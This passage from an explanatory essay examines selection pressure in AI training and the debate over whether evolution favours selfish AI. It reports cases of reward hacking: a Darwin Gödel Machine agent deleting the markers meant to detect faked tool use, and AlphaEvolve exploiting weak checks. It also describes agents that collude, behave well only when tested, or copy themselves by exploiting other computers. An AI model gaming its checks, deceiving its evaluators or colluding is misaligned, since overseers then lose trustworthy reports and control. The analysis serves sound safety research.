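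In a second, clearer case, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from faking tool use, and scored agents from 0 to 2 on whether they avoided faking and really used their tools. To detect faking, they inserted markers when an agent used a tool and checked whether the model had imitated the markers in its own text. One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the faking. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect faking.

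The cheating agent scored higher than the honest one, so it would have been more likely to be chosen as a parent if both had the same number of offspring. But the trick came from a language model's rewrite, which belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that agents hacked more often when it was visible. They caught the cheat because the archive records every change.

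One successor, *Hyperagents* (2026), lets agents rewrite both their code for solving tasks and the procedure that generates improvements. Another, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), points out that such systems are open to reward hacking because their scoring rule is fixed. It evolves the evaluators along with the agents. To stop the two from drifting together, it promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator, so this protection is limited by the quality of those answers.

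Reward hacking is common in systems that evolve programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, describes it as a frequent failure. One user's program created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited checks that only approximated a requirement, such as those that tested whether a function was positive only at separate points. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a program meant to balance work among a language model's "experts" did so by giving 97% of them no weight.

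A search can also keep an exploit and lose a better, legitimate solution. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what a language model should keep in its limited working memory. In one run, the search found its best legitimate program at iteration 1,073 but did not retain it. The high score at iteration 1,264 came from a program that exploited a missing check on its output.

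*Let the Barbarians In* found that hacks were more frequent and subtler when the model could replace whole program files than when it could make only limited edits.

### Ratings and duplicated opponents

When agents play one another, the training program often uses Elo ratings as fitness. If an agent's rating is d points above its opponent's, Elo predicts that it will win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

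An agent gains points when it does better than predicted and loses them when it does worse. The ratings settle when every agent's predicted number of wins matches its actual number.

Suppose agent A beats agent B in 60% of games. A beats a weak agent, W, in 80% of games, while B, which specialises in exploiting W's mistakes, beats W in 99%. Now suppose we add copies of W, and every agent plays every other equally often.

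| Copies of W | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Higher Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 69.5% | A, by 3 points |
| 2 | 73% | 79% | B, by 46 points |
| 5 | 77% | 89% | B, by 141 points |
| 10 | 78% | 94% | B, by 229 points |

With ten copies of W, the ratings predict that B will beat A 79% of the time, although no agent has changed and B actually wins 40% of their games. A program that replaced lower-rated agents with copies of higher-rated ones would replace A with B. The copies of W distort the prediction because a single rating can't represent both B's success against W and its losses to A. If Elo predicted every pairing correctly, duplicates would not change the gaps between ratings.

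Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, warn that this inflation could cause problems when Elo guides PBT, because PBT creates a duplicate every time it copies an agent. They demonstrate the inflation with constructed results, not in a training run. Capture the Flag used ratings to decide which agents to copy, but it mostly matched agents of similar skill, so strong agents would have had few chances to raise their ratings by beating many weak ones. The bias is better documented in evaluation. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that redundant data can skew the Elo ratings of language models.

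### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating that duplicate agents do not affect. It is based on a game in which two players each choose an agent, or a mixture of agents, and the payoff is the logarithm of the odds that one player's choice beats the other's. The method finds the Nash equilibrium mixture or, if there are several, the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its expected log-odds against this mixture.

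In the example above, A beats everyone more often than not, so the equilibrium is to choose A every time. A's rating is 0, B's is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and W's is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Adding more copies of W changes neither the equilibrium nor the ratings.

Nash averaging also works when no agent is best. If three agents play like rock, paper and scissors, with the usual winner winning 99% of the time, adding a second scissors raises rock's simple average of log-odds from 0 to 1.15 and lowers paper's to −1.15. In the Nash mixture, the two scissors agents share the one-third weight that the single scissors had, and every agent still scores 0. A program that copied agents by Nash average would have no reason to replace paper with rock, but it also could not use the ratings to choose which agent to copy.

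Nash averages can change abruptly. If A beat B in 51% of games, A would still be the standard of comparison, but at 49%, B would replace it. W's rating would then drop from −1.39 to −4.60 even though W had played no differently. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that, when the method compares agents on tasks, it may base its ratings on just a few tasks and ignore the rest of the data. Removing duplicates also doesn't remove bugs, so the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents could still have ranked first.

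### Losing to an ally

An agent could also raise another's rating by losing to it on purpose. If two agents start with equal ratings and the program changes each rating by 32 times the difference between the actual and predicted results, the winner gains 16 points from the first thrown game and a total of about 110 from ten in a row. The loser's rating falls by the same amount, so selection would usually work against agents that throw games.

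Copies of the same agent could be an exception. Under truncation selection, an agent in the bottom fifth is about to be overwritten, so further losses make no difference to its survival. If it deliberately loses to a copy of itself that is just short of the top fifth, their shared policy may leave more copies. The agents would have to recognise copies of themselves, as "handshake" strategies did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is only theoretical, and nobody seems to have documented it in a PBT population.

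*AI Finds A Way* describes the closest case in training, which involves a method called PAIRED. One agent sets challenges for two others, an ally and a learner. The design gives the setter and the ally a common interest, because both are rewarded more when the ally outscores the learner by a wider margin. This is meant to produce challenges that are difficult but possible. When researchers tried PAIRED on a robot-control task in which the setter could apply forces during play, the setter appeared to tell the two agents apart, pushing the learner harder and making the task easier for the ally. The researchers never fully established how it recognised them, but the ally may have helped by returning to situations that revealed its identity.

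## How far does the argument from natural selection apply to training?

Some researchers expect natural selection to make AI systems selfish, and their argument does not depend on any particular game or scoring rule. They argue that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, inherit traits and multiply at different rates, and that it usually produces selfishness. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

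### The argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since there are many of them, people keep and copy some more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones.

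The next premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. An organism that protects itself and secures resources leaves more descendants in almost any environment, while altruism spreads only under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated interaction. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between humans and much more capable AI systems.

Hendrycks expects selection to be a strong force in AI development, because companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals. In lecture slides, he concludes that some misalignment, or conflict with what people want, is inevitable, because deception and power-seeking help a system's information spread (Hendrycks, 2024).

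*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AI systems' influence at humans' expense, whether or not the systems aim to do so. An agent that defects in the donation game gains at other agents' expense, but this may not harm any human. Evidence about one kind of selfishness is therefore not necessarily evidence about the other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that evolution may have favoured vengefulness, dishonesty and spite in humans, and that competitive multi-agent training could favour the same traits in machines. It also distinguishes selection from competition, which can occur even when nothing adapts.

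### The domestication objection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has often produced meek, obedient dogs, because breeders kill aggressive ones or stop them from reproducing. Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection alike, since the difference matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread, and that selection usually produces selfishness only when it is blind.

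Under one definition, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. That control does not make the population safe. Some breeders have deliberately produced vicious dogs, and an army could likewise select AI systems for lethality.

Boudry and Friederich also borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Engineers often change AI systems in large, deliberate steps, and companies copy ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Both practices make AI development less like evolution in the wild. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfish and dominant AI could well emerge if systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power.

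Charles Ofria's digital organisms had no aims, yet they evolved to "play dead" in his tests. This counts against Boudry and Friederich's answer to the worry that a system might work out what its breeders want and pretend to be docile. They argue that only an already selfish system would have a reason to pretend, so the argument behind the worry risks being circular.

The two philosophers add that a Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively. Ofria did respond, but his first fix failed.

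### Can breeders keep control?

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They are less confident that breeders will stay in charge. They argue that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other species.

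In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is a weak comparison for agents that write code and operate computers, because a chess program's skill is useless outside the game.

They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a small step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans chose the benchmarks that determine which agents become parents. He is right, but setting the criteria did not guarantee the intended result. When the researchers scored agents on whether they avoided faking tool use, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect faking.

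In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics.

Suppose an agent betrays its partner in one game out of 10,000. A designer who watches 1,000 games has only about a 10% chance of seeing a betrayal. But if the program scores agents on similar games, a betrayal that rare usually has little effect on fitness either, so selection can do little to spread it. Behaviour that is rare in tests but common elsewhere, as it was among Ofria's organisms, is more worrying.

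Müller and colleagues also report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Both sides concentrate on selfishness, which may be a mistake. Ramsey and Tao (2026) titled their paper *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The market that charged language models for tokens fits that claim, since it spread wrong answers although no agent pursued its own interest. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich and argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or sycophantic. But the paper also warns that a system that always agrees with its users could confirm unhealthy beliefs and make them more extreme.

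### Testing the premises on training populations

Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that face pressure to survive. PBT is an exception because it copies whole agents, and it meets Lewontin's conditions by design. Boudry also says that a deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, but in PBT an agent that wins by bluffing may leave an extra copy. AlphaStar's final league did not copy winners, so the argument's first premise fails there.

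Designers set the fitness score in PBT, but this control weakens selection for exploitation only if they choose a score that rewards it less. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on breeders using criteria that are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection. In a mixed-motive game, scoring agents by their own payoffs nearly reproduces the criteria of blind selection. Such a score favoured selfish reward networks in Wang and colleagues' randomly matched games, although nobody had wanted selfish agents.

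Inheriting learned weights makes selection faster. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of work by Müller and colleagues notes that evolving AI could pass on acquired traits and would not have to wait for useful random mutations. In PBT, these traits include habits that did nothing for the parent's score. Copying a whole network keeps skill and exploitation together, whereas sexual reproduction can separate a useful gene from a harmful one. Each copy usually has a single parent, so Boudry and Friederich's point about tangled lines of descent hardly applies. Faster selection would also help cooperation spread if the score favoured it.

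Learning can weaken the effect of copying. Suppose that copying raises a population's average exploitation rate by 0.02 each round, while the agents' own rewards favour a rate of 0.1. The average settles at 0.12 if learning closes half the gap to 0.1 between rounds of copying, and at 0.28 if it closes only a tenth. Learning may also make the agents more alike, leaving less variation for copying to act on.

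But this helps only if the rewards discourage exploitation. When rewards encourage it, learning can produce exploiters without any copying, as it did when language models learned by self-play in social dilemmas. Copying can also change what agents learn from, as it did with the reward tables in Capture the Flag, and learning would then amplify the effects of selection.

Training runs also last for relatively few generations. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to develop, unless somebody programs it. In Capture the Flag, changes to an agent's place in the population had to be at least 1,000 games apart, so each place could go to a new agent at most about 450 times. This limits selection for complicated behaviour that has to build up through many small mutations.

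A simple behaviour such as defecting can spread much sooner. Suppose one agent in 30 exploits its partners, and exploiters leave 10% more copies per round than other agents do. Ignoring chance, exploiters make up half the population after about 35 rounds. With a 1% advantage, this takes about 340 rounds. Short runs therefore protect mainly against exploitation that gives only a slight advantage. Learning can also shorten the process, because agents can learn exploitative behaviour that copying then spreads.

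Resetting exploiters, as AlphaStar's league did, weakens selection because it breaks the line of descent. Discarding agents that fail a test is less reliable. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect attempts to contain evolving AI with antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria, and Boudry accepts the comparison.

The same could happen inside a training run. A test might remove 90% of open exploiters but only 10% of hidden ones, which behave well while being tested. If there is one hidden exploiter for every 100 open ones at the start, and the two types otherwise multiply equally, the hidden ones would outnumber the open ones by about seven to one after three tests. The designer can at least delete the whole population and start again, which nobody could easily do with systems that had spread across the internet.

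The designer also decides which agent to use at the end. The drone-racing researchers could choose a safer policy over the one that finished first most often. But selection during the run limits the options. If 27 of 30 agents are exploiters, three alternatives remain. If all 30 are, the designer needs an older saved copy or a new run. Picking the agent with the highest score does not help, because it applies the same criterion as selection during the run.

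### Selection between products

Hendrycks's argument is mainly about competition between AI systems in the world, where no single designer sets the fitness score. The table compares this competition with a training run and with systems that copy themselves.

| | Training run | Market | Self-copying systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls copying | The designer's program | Many developers and customers | The systems themselves |
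| What brings success | A chosen score | Sales, costs and compliance with the law | Getting computing power and avoiding removal |
| How to stop it | End the run | Regulation, liability or withdrawal from sale | Find and delete the copies |

Boudry and Friederich argue that a competitive market can make products safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its workings less well, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness.

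The comparison with aviation works best when a product's faults harm its own customers, as a plane crash harms passengers. Someone who uses a bargaining agent may instead gain when it misleads the other side. The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained got much better prices than the untrained version, so a shopper would have good reason to prefer it, even if it gave sellers false information about its budget.

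Müller and colleagues object that many people can copy and modify openly available models, which looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose varied tastes made it less likely that one type would take over. This reply works when breeders want different things, as owners of sheepdogs and lapdogs do, but it fails when every breeder gains from the same trait, as owners of agents in the donation game would gain from defection. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, selfish instructions spread for this reason among users in groups of 64.

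Boudry argues that when makers select AI for engagement or attack, the harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution. He compares such AI to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. His argument may establish who is responsible, but it gives no reason to expect less exploitation.

Competition may also affect how companies train their models. If a scoring rule that rewards exploitation produces agents that sell better, the companies that use it can afford to train more of them, and other companies may copy the rule. Designers could still choose a better rule, but doing so would put their company at a commercial disadvantage. Boudry thinks the current pressure is against exploitation, because laboratories retrain models that appear deceptive. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has led companies to build better alignment tools.

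A market could also sustain a mix of aligned and self-directed behaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations that affect each other's growth, and finds that selection can favour such a mix when it grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone. As a simple illustration, suppose each self-directed system leaves three copies in a good year and none in a year when humans crack down, while each aligned system always leaves one. If good and bad years alternate, a purely aligned lineage stays the same size and a purely self-directed one dies out. A lineage whose members are self-directed a quarter of the time multiplies by 1.5 in a good year and 0.75 in a bad one, so it grows by 12.5% every two years. Occasional crackdowns might therefore keep self-directed behaviour uncommon without eliminating it.

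Breeding may become harder to distinguish from wild evolution as AI systems help to design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies how a system's traits could spread through its success in designing and propagating descendants. Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent systems to plan such changes, so the process would not be blind. But the systems would then be the breeders, and whether they favoured exploitation would depend on their goals.

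Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators first need a reproducible way to decide when a system is evolvable enough to require such controls. They propose that existing risk assessments measure evolvability separately from a model's capabilities or its tendency to deceive.
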